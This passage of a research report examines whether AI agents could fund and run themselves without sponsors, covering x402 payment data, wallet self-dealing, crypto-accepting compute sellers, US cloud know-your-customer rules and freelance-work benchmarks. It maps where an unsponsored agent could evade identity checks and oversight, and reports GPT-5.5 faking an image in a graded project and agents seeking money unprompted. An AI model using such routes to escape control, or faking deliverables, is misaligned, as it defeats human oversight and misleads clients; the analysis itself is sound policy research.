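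Switching currencies has drawbacks. Bitcoin's value fluctuates, and few sellers outside Russia's sanctions-evasion networks have a reason to accept A7A5. A criminal market can tell its customers which token to use, but an agent buying computing power has to pay in a currency the seller accepts.

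## Measurements of payments made by AI agents

An agent that pays in stablecoins leaves a public record, so researchers can estimate how much agents spend and look for companies that handle most of the payments. Nearly all the measurements cover x402, a payment protocol that the US exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. Most x402 payments seem to go between linked wallets rather than from a buyer to an independent seller, so the protocol's large totals may overstate how much agents actually buy.

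### How x402 works

Web servers answer requests with numbered status codes, such as 404 when a page doesn't exist. The engineers who built the web set aside code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, but fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic, as Visa explains, and the code went unused. In x402, payment is part of an ordinary web request:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a search result or an answer from a language model.
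2. The server replies with code 402, a price, an address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move that amount to that address, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. A service called a facilitator checks the signature, posts the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

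The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and nobody has to approve the purchase. The facilitator can refuse to post a payment, but it can't change the amount or send the money to someone else.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for TRM Labs, lists three other protocols. Google's AP2 is a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user buy from a merchant during a conversation with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, handles payments between programs for services such as model requests.

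AP2 and ACP are designed for agents that shop on a user's behalf, so they matter less for an agent without a sponsor. MPP is closer to x402 but newer. Visa counted about $25,000 in MPP payments in the first few weeks after the protocol launched in March 2026. MPP also accepts payments made without a blockchain, which Dune's public dataset *Agentic Payments* excludes.

### The headline totals

Chainalysis published its report, *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, on 14 October 2026. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives Chainalysis's count of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, up to the end of September. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the count was about 1,500 in mid-2025 and that more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research,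 expected growth to be exponential.

A month earlier, *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) had reported that x402 volume was down 93% in 2026. Both figures can be right, because a running total keeps rising even when volume collapses. The most detailed study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. About 81% of the payments it counted on Base were made before 2026.

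Much of the early growth came from PING, a joke token that people could create only by making an x402 payment, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). In an earlier report covered by crypto.news, Chainalysis found that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value. Most payments are therefore tiny, and a small number of larger ones account for most of the dollar total.

The published totals also count different things. The largest comes from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

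| Source | What it counts | Period | Payments | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling and colleagues | Payments through known facilitators on Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Payments through known facilitators on Solana, another blockchain | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
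| Visa | x402 payments, minus those identified as tests or self-dealing | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | x402 payments on Base | To September 2026 | 138.5 million | Not given |
| Bitquery | All signed USDC transfers on five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Chainalysis's count covers three more months than Ling and colleagues' count but is only slightly higher. Bitquery found 9.7 million signed transfers on Base in August alone, so Chainalysis probably uses a narrower definition. Visa's totals give an average payment of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP, although Visa writes that the average is a fraction of a cent. The median may well be that low.

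The totals disagree partly because nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. The request and the 402 reply pass between the agent and the server, and the blockchain records only a signed USDC transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counts all such transfers and treats the result as an upper limit. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) also uses signed transfers to measure x402 on Base. Ling and colleagues count only transfers posted by 30 known facilitators.

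### Why Bitquery's total is so large

Bitquery's $2.59 billion for one month is about 49 times Hodge's total for 16 months. Bitquery's figure includes signed transfers that have nothing to do with x402, because businesses can use the same method for any USDC payment. About 88% of the money went through one contract on the Arbitrum network that moves USDC between blockchains. The median transfer through that contract was $749, and one was for $10 million.

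Without that contract, the total falls to $317 million, which still includes $87 million that went to a trading venue on Polygon. Ling and colleagues found a similar gap on Base, where only 6% of the $772 million in signed transfers went through the known facilitators.

Bitquery instead looked for agents by searching for very small payments. Two repeating patterns made up 83% of the payments it found. On Base, one wallet paid the same address roughly 0.7 cents about three times a second for 52 days. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million one-cent payments to a few dozen others. Bitquery says agents on the two blockchains together moved about $57,000 in August, but the one-cent payments alone add up to that much. The Base wallet would have added about $55,000, roughly doubling the total. Outside these two patterns, Bitquery found about 2.2 million very small payments a month.

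### Does the money leave the group?

Facilitators pay the network fees, so an owner with many wallets can generate millions of payments at almost no cost. Some owners have a reason to, because public rankings list services by number of payments and some token projects use the same figures to promote themselves. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base came to about $356,000, or $143,000 by a second method.

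Ling and colleagues looked for fake trading by testing whether the money ever left the payer's own group. The signs that investigators look for in other markets are automated traders, identical amounts and activity at regular intervals. These don't help much here, because a real agent that pays a tenth of a cent for every search would show all three.

Suppose someone sends $50 to each of 300 wallets, the wallets spend it at one shop, and the shop returns all the money to the funder. The ledger would show thousands of sales, but nobody outside the group would have received anything. To detect this, the team mapped the x402 payments, the deposits that funded the paying wallets, and the transfers that emptied the sellers' wallets.

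They grouped wallets that had the same funder, provided that the funder dealt almost entirely with that group. Unusual patterns shared by many addresses could also link them. The team did not group wallets merely because they had received money from the same exchange, which would have made thousands of unrelated customers look like one owner. They then divided the payments into three classes:

| Class | What the transfers show | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
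| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money left the group | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but the group isn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group the team could link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. The evidence that these payments were fictitious is very strong, because a wallet that pays itself hasn't bought anything from anyone else.

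The internal class is harder to interpret. Its largest group belongs to lnpay, which advertises a payment gateway. A funder distributed $10,000 among 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address, which received about $416,000 in total. The address returned 98% of this to the funder, and the same money circulated repeatedly.

A payment company could produce a similar pattern if it held wallets for customers' agents and used the blockchain to keep its internal accounts. Ling and colleagues accept this and don't accuse lnpay of faking its business. They claim only that such payments can't count as purchases from independent sellers. They also calculated that if every group linked only by shared funding were independent, fictitious and internal payments would still make up 72% of the total, compared with 85% in the main result.

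### How much is independent?

Ling and colleagues estimate that independent payments were worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure counts every payment they couldn't prove was fictitious, including those in the internal class. Without that class, it falls to $12.8 million.

The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true amount could be much higher, because some independent services aren't in the catalogue. It could also be lower if some buyers and listed sellers had the same owner but left no link that the team could find.

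The team also trained models to classify payers in the unattributed group, and the models flagged 88% of them as behaving like manufactured traffic. The team trained the models on seven people's opinions of 438 wallets, not on wallets with known owners. Real agents can look much like manufactured traffic, so this result is weak evidence, and Ling and colleagues leave it out of their limits.

Independent payments also need not come from AI. Wallets that paid services in the catalogue tended to be busy at certain hours of the day, which suggests that many made payments for people who were awake at those hours. Wallets in the fictitious and internal classes were active at a much steadier rate. A fully autonomous agent might also work around the clock, so the timing of its payments could resemble the manufactured traffic more than a genuine customer's activity.

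### How much comes from agents?

Hodge tried to separate agents from other software, first by removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. The lower total may still include some internal traffic, since a group with hundreds of wallets, such as lnpay's, could easily supply ten apparent buyers.

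Hodge then applied two tests to what was left. The permissive test kept wallets whose payments averaged less than $1 and varied in price. The strict test also required a wallet to continue this pattern for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. The permissive test attributed 7.5% of the money, or about $1.9 million, to agents, and the strict test attributed 0.6%, or about $150,000.

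These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that agents pay varying prices. Hodge acknowledges that many agents may do one job and pay one service repeatedly. A self-funding agent that bought all its model requests from one company at a fixed price would fail both tests, but an ordinary program that bought several kinds of data could pass them. Agent spending could therefore lie outside Hodge's range.

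A registry entry doesn't necessarily represent a separate agent either. *The Web4 Agent Economy* found 20,922 registered identities that offered tools to other software, but could link them to only 605 wallets, of which 445 were active.

### How many agents could this money support?

Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That range is consistent only with the strict test, which gives an average of about $9,600 a month since May 2025. The permissive test gives about $120,000. The table compares these estimates with the hypothetical agent's running cost of $720 a month.

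| Estimate | Spending per month | Agents it could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hodge, monthly range for 2026 | $5,000 to $11,000 | 7 to 15 |
| Hodge, permissive test | About $120,000 | 167 |
| Ling and colleagues, money reaching catalogue services | About $20,100 | 28 |
| Ling and colleagues, everything not proved fictitious | About $2.2 million | About 3,000 |

Far more agents could be using x402 than paying for the computers they run on, because a developer probably pays for the computer in most cases while the agent buys small extras. Model requests are the largest category of purchase, followed by data and search, according to FintecDaily's account of the Chainalysis report. An agent that bought its model requests through x402 would be paying part of its own running costs.

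The x402 counts also leave out payments that agents make in other ways, such as renting a server with an ordinary stablecoin transfer. But they do suggest that there isn't yet a large population of agents that support themselves by selling to one another through x402.

Bitquery found that the median seller on Base collected $2.50 in August 2026, and that fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything that month. Ling and colleagues matched the 25,163 offers in the catalogue to 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

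At Base's median price of 0.6 cents, an agent would need 120,000 sales a month to cover a $720 bill. Only 95 sellers on Base received at least 1,000 payments in July. An agent could charge more for more valuable work, and a few sellers have lasting businesses. About three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers that received at least ten payments in July were still trading in August. But most sellers earn far less than Qu and colleagues' second level requires, and these data don't show how many of them are agents.

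### The companies in the middle

x402 lets sellers accept payments without an exchange or bank, but a few companies still handle most of the traffic. Circle may have the most power over it. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money was in USDC, in a test that would have counted any token. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto*, gives 98.8%. Circle can freeze USDC at any address, although it has done so much less often than Tether has with its own token. Nearly every seller in the catalogue asks for USDC, so an agent that kept its savings in bitcoin would have to get USDC before buying from most of them.

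Payments are also concentrated among a few facilitators. Coinbase posted 64% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, and a facilitator called Dexter posted 68% of those on Solana. The concentration looks even greater in Bitquery's more recent data, where twenty wallets posted about nine in ten payments on Base. All twenty had received money from the same wallet in the same instalments, but Bitquery couldn't establish who runs them.

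A facilitator can refuse an agent's payments, but this is weaker than a freeze because the agent keeps its money. The seller could switch to another facilitator, and Ling and colleagues list 30 on Base. The seller could also accept an ordinary transfer, for which the agent would pay the network fee itself. Coinbase's market share therefore seems to result more from convenience than from a lack of alternatives for sellers.

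Coinbase introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, which provides a rough test of how much the traffic depended on the company. Payments on Base fell by about 684,000 a day, the largest lasting drop in the study. However, several of the biggest groups were also winding down that month, and Ling and colleagues can't separate the two effects. Much of the lost traffic was probably internal, so the drop doesn't show how a paying customer would respond to losing a facilitator.

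Monitoring agents is difficult even for a company that handles most of their payments. Hodge points out that each payment is too small to trigger most value-based checks, while the number of payments is far above the level that checks for human customers were designed for. Owners can declare in a public registry that an agent's address is theirs, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claim.

### Where agents' money comes from

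Developers usually supply the money. Grigera Naón describes how a developer loads a wallet with stablecoins, typically USDC, and lets the agent spend them without asking for approval each time. Amazon's cloud business added a similar service in May 2026, according to FintecDaily. Its customers choose a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe, fund it with USDC, and let their agents pay for services. The companies involved have at least one customer they can ask about these agents' payments.

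Chainalysis found that the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of the active wallets it followed received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work rather than experiments. But groups that circulate their own money would produce the same pattern. In one group that Ling and colleagues studied, the seller's address funded a payer and got the money back 16 seconds later.

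Shared treasuries fund many of the wallets. On Solana, a single funder made the first deposit into 57% (about 128,500) of the 227,133 wallets that paid through x402. This doesn't prove that one person controls them all, because companies that hold agents' wallets for customers often fund them from one account. Whoever controls the treasury could still stop topping up all of them at once, but this would have little effect on an agent whose income comes from its own customers.

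Ling and colleagues found that the three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times received their first deposits from Binance and Gate, two large exchanges. But nobody appears to have measured what share of all x402 money came from exchanges. Ling and colleagues don't estimate it, and neither do Hodge, Bitquery or the published accounts of Chainalysis's report.

A useful estimate would have to trace money back through the treasuries and exclude circular transfers. Otherwise, those three wallets alone would make about a fifth of all payments on Base look like exchange-funded spending. Even then, the estimate would be of little use for judging control over a self-funding agent. If a customer bought USDC at an exchange and paid the agent with it, the money would trace back to an exchange that had identified the customer but might never have dealt with the agent.

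## Sellers of computing, cryptocurrency and customer identity

Most x402 payments are for a few cents or less, but an agent's largest regular bill is usually for running its model. The agent can pay that bill without an exchange only if it can buy enough computing with cryptocurrency, and it can stay anonymous only if the seller doesn't ask who is paying.

### Renting chips or buying answers

An agent's costs depend heavily on whether it rents chips to run its own copy of a model or buys requests from a company that runs one.

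Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. It has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least seven chips and in practice a server with eight. At Runpod's May 2026 price of $2.99 per chip per hour, renting that server for a 720-hour month costs $17,222. At one byte per parameter, the model would need two such servers, which would cost $34,445 a month.

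The hypothetical agent that spends $720 a month could rent the eight-chip server for only 30 hours a month. It would instead have to pay a seller of model access for each request, which costs far less because one server can process many customers' requests at once. An agent with a small budget therefore depends mainly on these sellers. They can also notice misuse more easily than a company that rents out chips, because the agent's instructions pass through their systems.

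An agent might still have reason to run its own copy of the model, since a company that sells requests can cut the agent off or withdraw the model. To do so, it would have to earn about 24 times as much, which would take almost 2.9 million sales a month at the median x402 price on Base of 0.6 cents.

### Who accepts cryptocurrency

Practices vary between companies of the same type, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

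| Type of seller | Does it take cryptocurrency? | What does it ask about the buyer? | How much can it offer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large cloud companies | Rarely | Usually a card or bank account, a phone number and billing details | The most |
| Specialist GPU clouds | Some do, often through a payment processor | Account details and any identity check required for the payment method | A lot, though large customers reserve much of it for years |
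| Resellers of model access | Some do | Often only account details | Whatever they can buy from companies that run models |
| Small hosting firms | Some do | Varies widely | Mostly ordinary servers without AI chips |
| Decentralised networks | Most do, often in their own token | Often only a wallet address | Little |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud computing services. Opening an AWS account normally requires a payment card and a working phone number. AWS may never see the customer's passport, but the card links the account to somebody a bank has identified. A seller that accepts cryptocurrency loses this link and must either check the customer's identity itself or accept customers without a check. Google Cloud announced in 2022 that it would accept cryptocurrency through Coinbase, but at first only from a small group of customers in the blockchain business.

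A seller can accept cryptocurrency tokens and still screen the buyer. Two examples are Runpod, one of the smaller computing specialists, and Cloudflare, which is much larger but sells mainly network services.

Wu describes another group of specialists, former bitcoin miners. Their mining chips can't run AI, but their sites have cheap power, cooling and the grid connections that now take three to five years to obtain. Eleven publicly traded miners have committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI, enough for about 1.8 million H100s if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The miners' customers are companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave, which sign contracts worth billions of dollars. An anonymous buyer could get this capacity only through a company that resells it.

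Resellers of model access matter more for the $720 agent. Qu and colleagues cite two that accept cryptocurrency and describe the wider market for computing bought with cryptocurrency as growing. But they write that a self-funding agent may still depend on an "identity-gated account". If that account requires a person's name, the agent can't get access with money alone.

Some sellers no longer require an account. According to digitalbytes, in *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores*, in February 2026 a blockchain infrastructure company began letting agents sign up with only a wallet, which serves as both identity and means of payment. The company's "compute credits" pay for access to blockchain data, so an agent couldn't use them to run a language model.

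An agent's own program, as distinct from the model it calls, runs easily on an ordinary server that costs a few dollars a month. A small hosting firm can keep the program and its wallet online, but the agent still has to buy the model's answers from somebody else.

### Charging agents is different from renting to them

In June 2026 AWS (2026) announced a feature that lets the owners of websites that use AWS charge AI agents for access to their pages and data. The agents pay the website owners in USDC through x402, so the feature does not mean that AWS itself accepts cryptocurrency.

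The money goes to the website owner's wallet, with Coinbase as the facilitator. AWS doesn't process the payment or take a fee. An agent can use the feature to buy a newspaper article, but not to rent one of Amazon's machines.

The feature does show how a seller could treat unidentified agents differently. AWS sorts more than 650 kinds of AI bot and agent into "verified" and "unverified". A verified agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key or connects from a documented range of internet addresses. The website owner can charge each group a different price, let it in free, block it, or give it a puzzle meant for humans. Verification establishes whose software is making the request, but not who told the software to make it or whose money it is spending.

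### How much decentralised networks can supply

A decentralised computing network matches customers with people and companies that have spare chips, and usually handles payments in its own token. If these networks were large, rules for cloud companies would have little effect on an agent, because it could rent from thousands of small suppliers instead.

The advertised size of these networks is misleading. Wu reports that io.net, one of the best-known, lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day, depending on the measure. The larger number includes devices that registered in the past and fake ones from an attack in 2024. No independent body checks such claims.

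Even if all 7,000 active devices were H100s and could be linked in groups of eight, they could run only 875 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2. The lower figure of 2,000 devices would allow 250 copies. The real numbers are probably much smaller, because networks like this also accept weaker chips, and a model runs slowly when split between machines in different places.

According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports suggest that Chinese companies could be renting computing equal to 670,000 H100s from foreign clouds. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's total by about 60%, which implies a total of roughly 1.8 million, including the rented computing. Even if all of io.net's active devices were H100s, it would have at most 0.4% of that total, and a smaller share of the world's stock.

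The networks' revenue is also small. Akash, another network, earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025, roughly what 155 H100s would bring in at Runpod's 2026 price. Bittensor, the largest of those Wu discusses, had revenue of $43 million in the first quarter of 2026. The former miner Hut 8 will average more than twice that per quarter from leasing a single campus in Louisiana.

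The networks' low prices may not last either. Chutes, the leading part of Bittensor, pays its suppliers 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. If customers had to cover those rewards, a $720 bill would become $14,400 to $28,800. Suppliers might accept less, however, and in December 2025 Bittensor halved the rate at which it issues new tokens, which should narrow the gap. Wu points out that large cloud companies also subsidised their early growth.

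These networks are too small to replace the cloud, but they could probably support a few hundred agents that made do with a model like Covenant-72B. More than 70 independent operators on Bittensor trained the model in early 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and matched commercially used open-weight models on standard tests. At one byte per parameter, it would just fit in the memory of a single H100.

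### Proposals to identify cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known case for identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that a government can control rented computing more precisely than exported chips, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Under their scheme, providers would verify customers who used more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk cases. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that it covered developers of the most advanced models and exempted most other customers.

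In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule with a broader identity check. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule would require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their customers' identities and ensure that their foreign resellers do the same. Commerce could also restrict particular customers or countries. BIS compared the checks to know-your-customer rules in other industries and listed fraud, theft and terrorism among the risks.

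The rule targeted foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking every customer for some information. The 2021 executive order behind the rule called for records of how each foreign customer pays, including any cryptocurrency wallet address. With these records, investigators who had traced payments to a cloud company could match an agent's wallet to a customer account.

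The proposal also had a separate part on AI. Sidley's *New Know-Your-Customer and Reporting Rules Proposed for Cloud Providers* describes a duty to report when a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. That part was based on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

BIS has not put the proposal into force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 guide from a company that sells identity checks, still described the final rule as forthcoming, with providers expected to get a year to comply.

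### The November 2026 rule

The main US measure of 2026 is an interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions in this way.

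The rule, in force since 19 November, controls the supply of chips to data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Renting that many at Runpod's price would cost $1.6 million a month.

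An agent on eight H100s would use about 1% of the limit, and an agent with no sponsor has no headquarters. The rule could still affect such an agent indirectly, because the limit applies to the combined use of all covered customers at a data centre or across a linked group of data centres. A large operator therefore has to know where its customers are based to add up their use. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

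An operator with thousands of anonymous customers would struggle to show that it had met this demand. But an operator with fewer than 760 H100s and no linked sites can't exceed the limit, whoever its customers are. The rule therefore puts the least pressure on the small sellers that an anonymous agent would be most likely to use.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has considered giving the US Bureau of Industry and Security clearer powers over rented computing. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, eeNews Europe reports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that the bill still needed the Senate's approval and told companies to expect more customer verification.

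The House and Senate versions would cover different sellers. IAPS reads the Senate version as limited to infrastructure, meaning rented machines on which customers run their own software. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, where the provider runs more of the system and the customer trains or operates a model on top. The House version seems broad enough to include finished software, and therefore access to a model. Only the House version would probably matter for an agent that buys model requests from a reseller. The Senate version is also limited to people and organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and neither version would by itself make sellers identify every customer.

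It is unclear whether another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require identity checks. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), an announcement from Josh Gottheimer's office, says the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. In the announcement, co-sponsor John Moolenaar says the bill will "require" companies to verify who their users are, but the description of the bill's contents includes no such requirement.

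### Privacy, cost and small customers

Identity checks would affect many people who have nothing to do with dangerous agents. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to rent a server without giving a name, and hackers can steal the passport copies a company stores. Customer records could also reach governments more easily. According to Gottheimer's office, US law generally bars cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, and the Cloud Security Act would create an exception for reports of suspected misuse.

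One reply is that an outside company could verify the customer and send the seller only a confirmation, so the seller wouldn't need to keep the passport. Proof's x401 protocol does something similar for agents. Fewer companies would hold sensitive documents, but the one doing the checks would become a more attractive target.

There is a similar dispute about cost. Sidley expected the 2024 proposal to raise providers' compliance costs and legal risks. Commerce replied that many providers and foreign resellers already collected the required information, so the rule would mostly set a common baseline. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* suggested that this might be a "pious hope", given how many companies the rule would reach. Commerce's reply is more convincing for large clouds that bill by card or contract than for sellers that take tokens from customers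 they know only by email address. A fixed cost also adds proportionally more to small purchases. If a check cost $2, it would add 20% to a first order of $10 and almost nothing to a month's rent for an eight-chip server.

Egan and Heim's threshold would answer much of both objections by exempting small customers, but it would also exempt most agents. The 2023 executive order set its main reporting threshold for AI models at 10^26 operations. An eight-H100 server running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 1,000 years to perform that many. A threshold low enough to catch one agent would also catch students, small companies and researchers who rented the same kind of server. A rule could instead check small customers only if they pay with cryptocurrency, since a bank has already identified those who pay by card. That would spare most people, but anyone who used cryptocurrency for privacy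 would lose that privacy.

### Do the sellers need exchanges?

The argument that the ramp moves from the agent to the seller assumes that a seller paid in tokens must convert them to dollars. Most sellers probably must do so eventually, because they have bills to pay in dollars, but they may be able to wait longer than the argument implies.

An H100 that rents for $2,153 a month uses about $108 of power in that time, at 1.5 kilowatts and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chip and its share of the server and network cost $35,000 and last four years, the hardware adds about $729 a month. These costs are illustrative, and the seller also has to pay for its building, staff and taxes. US federal taxes are due in dollars even if all the seller's income is in tokens.

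A seller that borrowed to buy the hardware would need at least $837 a month for the loan and power, before interest. A seller that owned the hardware outright would need only $108 a month plus its other running costs, so it could keep most of its tokens for a while. It would eventually have to convert them to replace the chips, unless its supplier accepted tokens.

A seller with many card customers may not need to convert its tokens into dollars. Suppose it takes in $1 million a month, of which $100,000 is in tokens, and its bills and taxes come to $850,000. The $900,000 from card customers covers these costs, so the seller can keep the tokens as savings. It needs an exchange only when its token income is larger than its profit, or when its owners want to spend the profit in dollars. Someone who rents out a gaming computer through a decentralised network may not need to convert tokens either,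 because a salary can pay the electricity bill.

Little direct evidence is available on what sellers do with their tokens. The closest evidence comes from bitcoin miners, who receive cryptocurrency but pay for power and buildings in ordinary money. Wu cites a report that Core Scientific, which hosts CoreWeave's machines, planned to sell most of its bitcoin in 2026 to fund its move into AI. That fits the view that large sellers have to convert their cryptocurrency into ordinary money, although the company could hold bitcoin for long periods first. Wu also attributes part of the fall in Akash's dollar revenue during 2025 to the lower price of its token, which would matter less if suppliers could pay their bills in the token.

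The AWS feature at first paid website owners in stablecoins, but Stripe announced that owners would soon be able to receive the money in their bank accounts. The companies evidently expect some sellers to want dollars. This is weaker evidence, though, because a website owner's needs may differ from a cloud company's.

Decentralised networks could depend on exchanges more than their design suggests. Chutes pays its suppliers mostly in token rewards, which can cover an electricity bill only if somebody will buy the tokens. If exchanges stopped trading a network's token, its price would probably fall and some suppliers would leave. Exchanges could damage the network this way without knowing anything about its customers, but the damage would affect lawful users as much as any agent using the network.

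Many sellers never deal with an exchange because a payment processor does it for them. Stripe, for example, normally credits sellers in dollars when customers pay in stablecoins. The processor has more direct control over the agent than the seller's exchange would, because it sees the paying wallet and can reject the payment before the seller provides any computing. An exchange that receives a month's revenue from the seller can only object after the agent has used the computing.

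## Trials and incidents in which agents earned or spent money

Even if a seller accepts an agent's tokens, the agent still has to earn them. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can do work that people would pay for, and a few agents have publicly held real money. Others have accessed outside computers or tried to make money without being asked.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that uses real freelance jobs in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers from Upwork supplied 550 finished projects, and the team kept 240, including floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large projects raise the mean price to $632.60.

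The AI gets the client's instructions and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human experts then vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the professional's. In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%).

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026. The Decoder had first reported 16.1%, based on the 218 projects experts had graded by the time the US government restricted access to the model. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

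Human graders are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. The judge passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, while human experts passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. An agent that did this to a paying client might have to refund the payment.

The agents tested for the index redid work that people had already sold, and no client paid them, though Qu and colleagues cite the index as a demonstration of agents completing projects on Upwork. The published prices allow a rough estimate of what the agents might have earned.

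If clients paid the professional's price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent's average income per attempt would be its success rate multiplied by the average price, $632.60. This assumes that the agent was equally likely to succeed at any price. The table compares this income with the most that the testers let each agent spend on a project.

| Agent | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit |
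| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, would have roughly broken even if it had spent its whole budget each time. The testers set the limits high enough that most projects would finish below them, so Fable 5 might have made a profit too. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the average income would be $261, enough to cover even a $150 budget.

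The assumption about prices is reasonable, because the Center found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. But the estimate depends on the expensive projects. An agent that got only $200 jobs would earn an average of $83 per attempt at Fable 5.2's success rate. The testers also supplied a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed one, a data-centre chip.

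More importantly, the agent didn't have to find a client. Scale Labs left out projects that required direct contact with clients, so the agent also didn't have to negotiate a price, answer questions or collect payment. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that such self-contained tasks can't show that AI could do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

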